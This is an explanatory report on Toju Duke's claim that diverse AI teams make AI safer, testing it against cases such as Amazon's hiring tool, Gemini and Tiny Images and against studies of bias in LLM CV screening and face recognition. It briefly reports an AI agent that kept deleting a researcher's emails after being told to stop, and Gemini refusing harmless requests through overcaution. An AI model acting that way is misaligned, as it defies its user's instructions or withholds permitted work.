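# Toju Duke on diversity in AI teams as a matter of responsible AI and safety

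## Toju Duke's argument and where she has made it

Toju Duke is a London-based author and speaker on responsible AI, the practice of building and using artificial intelligence so that it does not harm people. She previously managed responsible AI programmes at Google and now runs Diverse AI, a membership organisation that tries to bring a wider range of people into the industry.

Most current AI systems learn from examples, known as training data, which people choose, collect and label. Duke argues that when these people are similar in sex, ethnicity and social background, they leave others out without meaning to, and the system then works badly for those others. This is usually called algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse or less fair results for one group than for another. Duke treats it as a matter of safety as well as fairness, since a mistaken identification can put an innocent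 person in a cell. She therefore sees including women, Black people and other underrepresented groups (those with a smaller share of AI jobs or of training data than of the population) as part of making AI safe.

Duke said in Future Medicine's *Responsible AI an interview with Toju Duke* (2023) that she took a degree in sociology and political science in Nigeria, worked for a non-profit there, moved to the UK for a master's degree and went into marketing. She then spent ten years at Google, first on advertising products, then as product lead for Google Travel in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and for the last two years as a programme manager for responsible AI in Google Research. Silicon Republic, which interviewed her in 2021, reported that she approached the responsible AI team herself, gave it a fifth of her time and then joined it full time on a six-month assignment. Outside Google,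 she managed the Irish chapter of Women in AI, a non-profit network, and then led its UK chapter for a year. In 2023 she launched Diverse AI, left Google and published *Building Responsible AI Algorithms*. Her SpeakerHub profile, *Toju Duke*, lists a second book, *Responsible AI in Practice*, dated 2025.

### The steps of the argument

Duke set out the argument most fully in an interview with the podcast Click Here, which The Record published as *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms*. The page has no date, but she speaks of the faked images of Taylor Swift as recent, which puts the interview in early 2024. When the interviewer asked why nobody had fixed algorithmic bias, Duke began with the development teams, who choose the data and build, test and release a system. She said, "They're literally 90% white men."

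She describes these men as having an ordinary preference for people who look and sound like them and move in the same social circles, and does not accuse them of malice. This preference causes harm early, while the team is assembling its data, because nobody in the room thinks about who is missing. In a 2026 interview with Martechvibe, *Giving Agents 100% Autonomy Will Only Lead to Failure*, she made a similar point about geography, saying that most datasets reproduce the lived experience of their developers, who come mainly from the West, especially the United States and Silicon Valley.

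Duke argues that a system that has seen few examples of a group makes more mistakes about that group or ranks its members lower. Her standard example is the hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after it marked down women's CVs. She also argues that such mistakes do harm. In 2021 she told Silicon Republic that she became alarmed when she learned of people wrongly accused because of a face-detection algorithm built on insufficient data. In the Future Medicine interview of August 2023, she expanded her examples to false arrests, false diagnoses and wrong predictions about which convicts would reoffend, and added that AI systems can sometimes lead to loss of life.

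The last step in Duke's argument, which she made in the Martechvibe interview, is that diverse teams find it much easier to identify unfairness, stereotypes, privacy problems, inconsistent data and "representational harms", meaning outputs that demean a group or leave it out. She credits this to their members' varied life experience. She also cited figures for higher creativity and profitability in diverse organisations, but that is a business claim, and her safety argument doesn't depend on it.

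Some of Duke's figures are imprecise. In *Championing Responsible AI*, a European Business Magazine interview that seems to date from 2023, she put the ratio of men to women in the industry at 70 to 30 and said it had hardly changed in years. If women hold 30 per cent of the jobs, white men cannot hold 90 per cent of them. She may have meant development teams in one case and the wider industry in the other, though she did not say so, and the 90 per cent figure is best not taken literally.

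Duke's argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that teams of similar people produce skewed data, which leads to faulty systems. To test this, a researcher would have to compare what differently composed teams build, or trace a known failure to a choice that another team would probably have made differently. The second is that a mixed team notices faults more easily, wherever the faults came from. To test this, a researcher would show the same faulty dataset or system to people of different backgrounds and count the faults each person finds.

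Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an image collection might contain few Africans because few had put photographs online when it was compiled. A preference for people like oneself would not have caused that gap, but a Nigerian engineer might well be the first to notice it. If the claim about causes is true, companies need to change who designs and builds their systems, whereas if only the claim about detection is true, a company could get much of the benefit from outside testers of varied backgrounds without changing its core team.

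Finding some faults doesn't require a particular background. Duke told The Record about her work with the team behind LaMDA, a large language model that Google was preparing to release. The team ran benchmarks (standard tests that give a score) that measured such things as whether the model referred to a nurse as he or she, and how often it mentioned women, men and non-binary people. Any engineer can run those tests, so if background matters, it probably matters earlier, when somebody decides what to measure.

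Another difficulty is that a team of a dozen people cannot include every group that Duke wants AI systems to reflect. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Toju Duke is committed to driving ethical AI frameworks* (2021), a profile for a campaign by the network Women in AI, gives her view that design teams must be diverse so that the systems reflect every race, culture, ethnicity, ability, age and sexual orientation. The argument therefore has to rest on more than who is on the team. Perhaps people who have been overlooked are quicker to ask who else is missing, or perhaps the data and the testers must cover the groups that the team cannot. Duke's practical advice mostly follows the second approach.

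### How her emphasis has changed

Duke was already making the point about teams in November 2021, the date of the profile for Women in AI, but she has not always emphasized it. When Silicon Republic asked her that same year what stood in the way of ethical AI, she named three obstacles, and the make-up of teams was not among them. The first was that some systems give results that even their makers cannot explain, and she cited mortgage software built on biased postcode data. The second was wrong labels, which arise because the people who label data have biases. Her example was Tiny Images, a dataset from MIT and New York University that its makers withdrew over racist and sexist labels. The third was public trust.

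In 2023 Duke still put data first when explaining bias in AI. In the Future Medicine interview she distinguished bias in datasets from people's conscious and unconscious bias, and discussed the datasets. She described six ways bias enters them, from a list by the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies at New York University. Historical bias, for instance, carries an old injustice such as the gender pay gap into the model, while representation bias comes from a sample that leaves people out, as when an image search for "CEO" returns white men. She also mentioned the lack of diversity in technology, but as her reason for joining Women in AI. In an article that draws on her first book and appears to date from late 2023, Verdict also reported that she traces bias in language models to the open-source data behind them.

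In an interview with The Record a few months later, Duke put the teams first in her explanation and money second. She said that making a dataset diverse is very expensive because someone has to travel to the Global South and record how people there live, and that companies weighing this cost against profit do not see the value.

By 2026 Duke was putting more emphasis on the profit motive. In AI Made Simple's *Toju Duke on Why Responsible AI Is a Business Strategy*, a podcast from early that year, the host asked why the industry keeps having the same conversation about bias without progress. Click Here had asked her nearly the same question, but this time she gave a different answer, which did not mention who was on the teams. She said that big technology companies build AI for profit, and that fixing bias gets no priority because it hurts particular groups and leaves most customers unaffected.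 She added that no regulation yet forces companies to fix what they have released, and that researchers do not fully know how to remove bias from generative AI, which produces text and images. As an example, she cited Google's Gemini, whose makers tried to correct one bias and introduced another they had not foreseen.

Both answers can be true, since one may explain how faults arise and the other why they stay. But they lead to different remedies, and a story Duke told in the podcast counts against relying on team composition alone. During her time at Google, someone proposed a project much like her current plan for a more representative image collection. People at Google had seen the gap, but the company turned the project down because it would have cost more than a million dollars.

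Her account of where skewed image data come from has also changed. She said in the podcast that before making their own dataset, she and her colleagues downloaded part of an open-source image collection and found that about 90 per cent of it was white men, with a few white women and very few Black people or people from India. She attributed this to who had internet access and who used sites such as Flickr when people were uploading the pictures. This is a different cause from a developer's preference for people like himself. A team that used such a collection without checking it could still be at fault, but for failing to detect the skew.

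Both interviews also contain a figure that has been given too much weight. When Click Here asked whether anything had changed since an official American study of face recognition in 2019, Duke answered that awareness had grown, and that any other change was "not more than 5%, and it's not measurable". The notes to the AI Made Simple episode state flatly that bias has improved by less than 5 per cent, although the figure was an impression and Duke had said so at the time.

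Duke's views on money are also somewhat inconsistent. She told Martechvibe that fairer advertising raises revenue, because the right advertisements reach customers whom outdated data would have excluded. Her example was an algorithm that shows expensive trainers to a young white man in a wealthy district but never to a young African American woman, because old records still class her neighbourhood as poor. Yet in the podcast she said that big technology companies neglect bias because fixing it yields little profit. The podcast's host offered a way to reconcile the two claims: a recruiter, hospital or bank using AI has more to lose from a biased system than the company that supplies it.

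### What she means by safety

Duke uses "ethical AI" for the aim that AI should benefit people and do them no psychological, mental or physical harm. She told European Business Magazine that responsible AI is the implementation and practical side of it. Her idea of safety is similarly broad. In the chapter *Safety* (2023) of her first book, she starts from the everyday wish not to feel in danger "physically, emotionally, or mentally", whatever the source of the threat. In this sense, a chatbot that encourages a man to kill himself and a biased system that gets someone arrested are both safety failures.

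Among AI researchers, "safety" often refers to the risk that very capable systems escape human control. Duke is mainly concerned with harm that is already happening. In her first book, in a passage that Verdict quoted, she wrote that AI is "not out to erase all of humanity" and called it a beneficial technology that people must learn to deploy safely. Her more recent interviews touch on control because companies have begun to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. She told Martechvibe that nobody should give an agent complete autonomy, and cited one that kept deleting a researcher's emails after its owner had told it to stop. She calls for human supervision and a plan for failures, but does not connect the problem to who built the agent.

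Her framework, as she summarised it for Future Medicine, has ten parts: responsibility, AI principles, data, fairness, safety, human-in-the-loop, explainability, privacy, robustness and AI ethics. The safety part includes benchmarks and adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs so that developers can build guardrails against them. The University of Birmingham's *AI can improve lives, but only if it's built responsibly* describes a 2023 lecture in which she recalled repeatedly telling colleagues to slow down so that they could finish their checks.

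Diversity enters this framework at two points, neither of which is the hiring of developers. One is the data. For healthcare, Duke recommended training systems on data that represents the world's populations and testing whether they narrow or widen existing health gaps. Where real pictures are too expensive, she has suggested synthetic data, which consists of artificial examples that developers generate from a smaller real sample. She told The Record that synthetic data still costs money and is only part of an answer.

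Duke also wants diversity among annotators, the people companies pay to label data or judge a model's outputs, for example as safe or unsafe. Their judgements directly shape many language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. If every annotator overlooks the same insult, training can reward it. This proposal applies the claim about detection to a job outside the development team, and it is perhaps the easiest of her proposals to test.

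Recruiting more annotators from underrepresented groups would make the labels more varied, but it would also put more people from those groups into one of the industry's worst jobs unless companies improved the work. In another part of the same interview, Duke said that annotators earn extremely low rates and that most of them suffer from post-traumatic stress after too much exposure to toxic material.

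The second book focuses more on measurement. It centres on a risk framework called SAFE-HAI (Safe Human-centered AI), which covers accuracy, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and several other principles. For this framework, Duke adapts Lorenz curves, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed in a population, so that auditors can quantify risk and inequality in a system. The resulting score measures the system's behaviour, regardless of who built it.

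### Diverse AI and its datasets

Duke launched Diverse AI in June 2023 with events in London and Edinburgh. Her co-founder is Steph Wright, head of the Scottish AI Alliance, which carries out Scotland's AI strategy. Both had led chapters of Women in AI, and BusinessCloud reported in about 2024 that they left because they wanted to work on more than gender.

Wright makes her own case, and parts of it are blunter than Duke's. She told BusinessCloud that if everyone around the table has a similar background, the product has a problem unless it is meant only for the people in that room. She also includes social class, mentioning people whose families have no history of going to university. Carter reports in *Diverse AI Inspires at its Scottish Launch Event* that, at the Edinburgh launch, Wright called the field's lack of diversity "a root cause of many of the negative impacts" of AI. Duke has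 generally claimed less, citing cost and profit as causes alongside the makeup of teams. Wright also wants attention for the project managers, marketers and administrators in AI companies, whom campaigns about technical jobs tend to overlook.

The organisation works on education, events and research. It began its community work with LGBTQ+ students, and Diverse AI's *Community Empowerment* describes them as a first case that could serve as a model for other groups. Members can join a directory meant to leave conference organisers no excuse for failing to find diverse speakers. The organisation had a little over 250 members when BusinessCloud wrote about it. By 2026 Duke put membership at more than 630, and told Martechvibe that the organisation had held 19 in-person events and reached over 2,000 people in three years. These figures measure its activity, but not whether any company's team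 or product changed as a result.

Duke wants programmes that support women already in technology as well as efforts to attract more, because she thinks the industry drives people out. When European Business Magazine asked what would help women in technology, she said companies should stop the "tech bro culture" and described a woman who was thinking of leaving the field after sexist comments from her own team. On race, Duke has mostly spoken about AI's effects and about missing data, although Silicon Republic noted in 2021 that she led a group of professionals working on problems in AI that affect people of colour.

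Diverse AI's most concrete response to biased data is Diverse Spectrum, a collection of 14,000 images it has released for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. A second version is in preparation. Duke told Martechvibe that it would hold 6.8 million images from 34 countries in Africa and Asia, but the figure in the AI Made Simple episode is five million, so the plan was evidently still changing in 2026. She intends to pay photographers from those countries to visit villages and remote areas and record people, their surroundings and their customs, including weddings and funerals. She then plans to put the collection online for anyone to use.

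Commissioning new photographs would avoid the problem IBM had with its Diversity in Faces dataset, which it withdrew after a backlash over taking pictures from the internet without owning the rights. Duke did not explain how the people in the new pictures would give their consent. The project would also address missing data without waiting for development teams to change, since a team of only white men could use the collection as easily as any other team. When she described the project in early 2026, she did not yet have the money for it.

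## The failures she cites and what caused them

Duke illustrates her argument with well-known failures of AI systems. The public record is detailed enough to trace the fault in five of them: Amazon's hiring tool, Gemini's false historical pictures, the "gorilla" label in Google Photos, a football question that the voice assistant Alexa could not answer, and the Tiny Images dataset. The record covers how these systems failed much better than who built them, and the reports name the makers only for Tiny Images.

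### Amazon's hiring tool

Dastin (2018) broke the story that October in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous sources who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Amazon's Edinburgh engineering office had been building programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team grew to about a dozen people. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts favoured men.

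The team had started from CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. It built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from those CVs. The models learned to give little weight to skills that were common across IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code, presumably because a term that nearly everyone uses barely distinguishes candidates. Incidental wording therefore had more influence on the scores. Verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs, raised a candidate's score. The word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", lowered it, and so did a degree from either of two women's colleges.

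The models could disadvantage women without being told which applicants were women. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, explained in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a system that looks for CVs like its training examples is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "women's" appears in 5 of every 1,000 old CVs and 50 of every 1,000 new ones. The word is then ten times rarer in the CVs used to train the model than in those it ranks, so a score based on resemblance falls whenever the word appears. This is a simplification, since Dastin does not say exactly what the models treated as a good CV.

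Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but could not rule out that the models would use other stand-ins for sex. It disbanded the team by early 2017. Bias was only part of the reason, because the models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random.

Duke described the tool more simply and harshly than Dastin did, telling The Record that it recognised only "male colleges and male names" and always dropped women's CVs. She dated the case to 2018, the year it became public. Dastin reported nothing about names or men's colleges, and penalising certain words is not the same as rejecting every woman. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody has shown how many women, if any, missed out on a job because of it.

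The fault came from the data and from the decision to treat them as a guide to good candidates. Dastin did not report the sex or background of the people in Edinburgh. A mixed team would have had the same ten years of CVs, though it might have questioned them sooner. The company noticed the problem within about a year. The fact that most past applicants were men certainly mattered, and it supports Duke, though for a different reason from the one she gives. If Amazon had attracted more women engineers in the preceding decade, the data would have been less skewed, whoever had built the tool.

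### Language models that screen CVs today

Employers now use large language models for the same job, and researchers can test the models directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took about 6,000 real American job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a telephone interview. That gave 24,024 pairs per model. A second set of pairs compared men with women.

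The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. The racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. Of the 12 newer models the researchers tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on either measure. The comparison's weakness is that only one model represents the earlier period.

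More realistic instructions can produce larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and found little bias when the task was simple. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. When they replaced candidates' names with membership of a college's alumni network, some models still treated candidates from historically Black colleges differently. Amazon's models had similarly picked up on women's colleges, but they marked down the candidates who had attended them.

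This reversal does not appear in every test. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) reported discrimination above all against Black men. According to the University of Washington (2024), the three models they tested ranked more than 550 real CVs under different names, and favoured white-associated names 85 per cent of the time and female-associated names only 11 per cent. The method may explain part of the difference. Wilson and Caliskan used models to retrieve the CVs that best matched a job description, which is closer to Amazon's search for resemblance, while Gao and colleagues asked chat models for a decision. But *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which had OpenAI's GPT score about 361,000 invented CVs, also found higher scores for women and lower ones for Black men. The results therefore seem least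 settled for Black men.

These results are evidence against the idea that AI systems reflect the people who build them. If they did, the direction of the bias should change only when those people change. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.12 points, while GPT-4o-mini, released fourteen months later, favoured Black names by 0.61. It is very unlikely that the company's staff changed enough in that time to explain the shift. The Chinese models are stronger evidence still, because very few Black Americans can have worked on any of them, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 each favoured Black names by 1.04 points and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 did so by 1.60.

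A likelier cause is post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and hypothesised that efforts to correct bias during post-training had caused this. If they are right, what developers decide to correct matters more than who they are, although a diverse staff may have been one reason they decided to correct bias.

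Such corrections can also miss some biases. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found models up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man, but they also recommended paying women less, in some cases around 89 cents for every dollar paid to a man. A developer who tested only the hiring decisions would have missed the older bias against women in the salary recommendations.

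### Gemini's false pictures

Gemini is the awkward case for Duke because its makers, as she acknowledged in AI Made Simple, were trying to do roughly what she asks. In February 2024 Google enabled its Gemini app to make pictures of people. Users soon shared images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that many were also angry at the app's apparent refusal to show white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Google suspended the feature about three weeks after launch and that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

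Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the developers had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The developers had therefore applied a deliberate design choice too widely, and nothing in Raghavan's account suggests that missing data caused the fault.

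On a more diverse team, a Black employee might have been quicker to see that a picture of a Black man in a Nazi uniform is offensive as well as false. But a tester of any background could have seen that it was false by typing a historical request before the launch. Users found the problem within three weeks. Raghavan did not describe the tests that Google had run, but he promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. A short list of requests with known right answers, such as the soldiers of a given army or the kings of a given country, would probably have exposed the problem, whoever wrote the list.

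Somebody still has to think of the list, and a weaker form of Duke's claim holds for that step. A team that agrees on a goal may test only whether it has reached the goal, for example whether pictures of doctors now include women, and never check whether it has gone too far. A colleague who doubted the goal or knew more history might have checked for that. But people of the same sex and ethnicity can differ in their view of the goal and their knowledge of history, and a team that is mixed in Duke's sense may still agree about what the product should do.

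### Google Photos and Alexa

The other two product failures fit her argument better, because in each case the person who found the fault belonged to the group it affected. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer of Haitian descent, found that the new Google Photos app had grouped pictures of him and a Black friend under the heading "Gorillas", as CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reported. Duke has told this as a story from 2016 about a man who searched his holiday photographs for the word "gorilla", but the app produced the heading without a search.

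She is right about what followed. Google's first fix did not work, so the company stopped using the "gorilla" label, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such failures. The label was apparently still missing eight years later. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) describes a New York Times test on 44 images, in which the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas or other primates.

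The cause is less certain. Yonatan Zunger, then chief architect of Google's social products, said that longer-term fixes would include better recognition of dark-skinned faces. This suggests that the training data had too few such faces or that the model handled them badly, but he did not say which. ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that he also said the software had labelled people of all races as dogs. So mistaking people for animals was a general fault, but labelling Black people as gorillas was much worse because it repeated an old racist insult.

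The two mistakes would count equally in an ordinary error rate, but a tester who had heard the insult would know that one was worse. Staff testing a photo app are also likely to use their own pictures, mostly of family and friends, so a team with no Black members could easily have missed the problem. Of the five cases, this is probably the one where the makers' backgrounds are most likely to have mattered. That is still an inference, because Google did not say publicly who had tested the app or on whose pictures. A varied set of test photographs would also have served just as well as a diverse team.

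Duke's football example is less accurate. She told The Record that in 2023 somebody asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, who was playing in the World Cup final, and that Alexa replied that there was no match. The match was actually a semi-final, played on 16 August. According to the BBC's *'Sexist' Amazon Alexa didn't answer Lionesses question*, Joanne Rodda, a senior lecturer in psychiatry with an interest in AI, asked for the result of that day's England–Australia football match, and Alexa said there was no match. When she added the word "women's", Alexa gave her the score. The BBC tried it and got the same results.

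Duke concluded that Alexa "does not even recognize female football as football", and Rodda saw it in roughly the same way, but the second answer shows that Alexa had the information. The system seems to have misinterpreted the question by taking "football" to mean men's football unless the user said otherwise. Amazon said only that its automated systems for understanding context and choosing the most relevant information had made an error, which it had fixed. When Rodda then asked about Arsenal's fixtures in October, Alexa gave her the men's and could not give her the women's even when she asked for them, so in that case information may also have been missing.

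Anyone at Amazon could have asked Alexa about a World Cup semi-final, and people who follow women's football were the most likely to. That likelihood depends more on interest than on sex, though the two overlap. Amazon gave no information about the team. Duke also cites the case as evidence that nothing had improved in the five years since the Amazon hiring tool. But a voice assistant that misreads a question has a different fault from a program that marks down CVs, so one cannot be used to measure progress on the other.

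### Tiny Images and the people who looked

Tiny Images was a collection of 79.3 million small pictures for training systems to recognise objects. Duke has said that it was in use for about five years before researchers discovered its offensive labels. The true figure is at least twelve years. The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset* dates the collection to 2008 and VentureBeat dates it to 2006, and its makers withdrew it in the summer of 2020.

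Nobody labelled the pictures by hand, so biased human labellers did not cause the failure either, although Duke had suggested to Silicon Republic that they did. Antonio Torralba, one of the dataset's makers, told The Register that they had copied 53,464 nouns from WordNet, Princeton University's database of English words. A program then searched for each noun on image search engines and stored the results under that noun. WordNet includes slurs, which is reasonable for a record of English, so the program collected pictures for those too. It stored nearly 2,000 images under a single racist slur.

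The offensive labels got in because the makers turned a word list into a set of labels without reading it. Torralba said that they had not known about them and "should have manually screened them". In their withdrawal statement, the makers added that the pictures were too many and too small for anyone to check reliably by eye. That reasonably explains why they could not clean the collection afterwards, but not why they missed the labels, which were ordinary words that a person could have compared with a list of known slurs in an afternoon. The makers of ImageNet, a collection of larger images also based on WordNet, reviewed their labels and by 2019 had found 1,593 potentially offensive ones among 2,832 categories of people.

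The three makers, Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman, are all men, and a colleague who had been targeted with such words might have thought to look for them. Yet the collection had been cited more than 1,700 times by 2020. Many of the people who cited it probably never opened the label list, but a group that large must have included plenty of women and people of colour, and none of them is known to have published a criticism.

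Two outsiders, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, audited the big image collections in *Large image datasets* (2020), examining the labels as well as the pictures. Prabhu was chief scientist at a privacy company, and Birhane, who was born in Ethiopia, was a doctoral student in Dublin. In earlier work, she had urged developers to start with the people their systems affect most. MIT withdrew its dataset after The Register passed on their findings.

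Birhane's background may well have shaped her choice of subject, which would support Duke's claim about detection. But she and Prabhu also had a method and a reason to look, and the case doesn't show how much each of these mattered. Neither was on the team that built the collection, so their success supports outside audits at least as much as it supports mixed development teams.

### The limits of case reports

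Even a complete record of these five failures could not show that homogeneous teams cause more failures. Journalists and researchers wrote about these systems because something had gone wrong, and nobody has compared them with similar systems from more diverse teams. If nine in ten teams consist largely of white men, roughly as Duke's 90 per cent would imply, then nine in ten failures would come from such teams even if their makeup had no effect on quality. To find an effect, a researcher would need to know how many systems from each kind of team fail and how many work well.

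The selection may also leave out evidence in Duke's favour. Faults that testers catch before release rarely make the news, so if diverse teams are better at catching them, most of their successes are missing from the record.

Public cases also tend to involve faults that people can see. Alciné had a screenshot and Rodda could repeat her question to the BBC, but a woman whom Amazon's tool had marked down would have had nothing to show. The Amazon case became public because five people talked to a reporter. Goodman told Dastin at the time that job candidates might never know an employer had used such a system on them.

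## Experiments and tests on whether the makers' background matters

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine learning engineers build the same system under controlled conditions, an unusually direct test of Duke's argument.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

About four-fifths of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' work experience. Of the whole group, 71 per cent were men. Fifty-two per cent were East Asian, 28 per cent white, 15 per cent Indian and about 5 per cent Black or Latino.

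Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application, then ran it on 20,000 people whose data had not been used to build it. These people had taken part in an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew how well each had done. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of candidates who were identical except for sex, and compared the predictions.

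The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data with realistic gaps. An earlier abstract, also called *Biased Programmers?* (2020), describes this data as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Another group received representative data. The other two groups received the skewed data, one with a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the other with the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for gaps in a sample.

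Skewed data caused most of the bias. Engineers with better data also worked longer and responded more to incentives, and this extra effort accounted for about a third of the benefit of better data. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by reducing the scatter of their errors, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

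Duke argues that similar people assemble skewed data, but the researchers supplied the data in this experiment, so it leaves open whether a different team would have collected better data. The main result is stronger evidence against her claim about detection. Engineers given the skewed data could have noticed who was missing and corrected for it, but women and minority engineers were not measurably better at this.

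The experiment could have missed a moderate difference between men and women, because it included only roughly 116 women across its four groups. It included only about 20 Black and Latino engineers altogether, so it provides almost no evidence about Black engineers. It is also an early result from a single task. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's public registration, gives its dates as May 2019 to January 2020, before companies began to build most language products on a few large models.

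### Why it matters that people make the same mistakes

Cowgill and colleagues did find a benefit from mixing men and women. Men and women were equally accurate, but two men's errors tended to be more alike than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair cancelled out more mistakes.

Suppose two engineers' predictions are right on average, and the errors of each have variance V, the average squared error. If the correlation between their errors is r, the average of the two predictions has this error variance:

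(V + V + 2rV) / 4 = V(1 + r) / 2

With an invented correlation of 0.8 for two similar engineers, the result is 0.9V, so the second engineer removes only a tenth of the variance. With a correlation of 0.4 for two less similar engineers, it is 0.7V. The difference grows with the size of the team. For n people the formula is V(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, which gives 0.82V for ten similar engineers and 0.46V for ten less similar ones.

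But averaging does not remove a bias that everybody shares. If both engineers underestimate women's scores by five points, so does their average, whatever the value of r. The women's programs showed no sign of being less biased than the men's, so a mixed pair would probably make better predictions overall without treating women any more fairly. VentureBeat, which had to correct its first report of the experiment after misreading the findings, still concluded that diverse teams reduce "compounding biases", although the averaging reduced errors rather than biases.

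The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, whereas a company team normally builds one model together. A colleague who makes different mistakes improves that model only if the others listen to her or the team has a procedure for using independent judgements.

### Face recognition and the developer's location

Face recognition provides evidence on a much larger scale, because independent laboratories test many companies' products on the same pictures. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match, which is false if the pictures show two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones.

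The best-known audit in this area is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) objected in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* to the common use of such results against face recognition, because sorting faces into male and female is a different task from deciding whether two pictures show the same person.

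In their own study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the one Duke's interviewer asked her about, they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Failures to recognise the same person in two pictures varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

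Several algorithms from China broke this pattern, with low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white ones. This seems to support Duke, since the engineers at a Chinese company are presumably mostly Chinese, but such a company can also get photographs of Chinese people more easily than of Poles or Nigerians. Grother and colleagues treated the developer's location as a proxy for the ethnic mix of its training data. They did not study the developers' staff or try to establish causes.

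Staff and training data vary together in this comparison, so it cannot separate their effects. That would require different teams to train software on the same pictures, or one team to train it on different pictures. The Cowgill experiment did something similar with maths scores, and there the data mattered most. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also lists under-representation in the training images as a possible cause of unequal false match rates. The Chinese results fit Duke's point about geography better than her point about hiring, because developers use the faces around them. A white engineer in Beijing would probably have used much the same pictures as his colleagues.

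A developer can also deliberately remove much of the difference. By 2019 the French company Idemia had submitted a search algorithm in which Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false matches between groups.

### Whether things have improved by more than 5 per cent

Duke told The Record in early 2024 that any change since the NIST study was at most 5 per cent and could not be measured. Change can be measured in face recognition, where NIST has been giving developers figures by demographic group since 2017. But a single percentage for the whole field would mean little. Grother and colleagues declined to average their results across algorithms, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

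Face recognition has clearly become more accurate overall. In his June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily. But he also showed an algorithm whose false match rate for men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 for Poles and 1 in 1,550 for Ghanaians, a fifteenfold difference.

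Products still differ greatly. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes one search algorithm that produced about 200 times as many false matches for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and another for which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The test database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to confuse them, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference.

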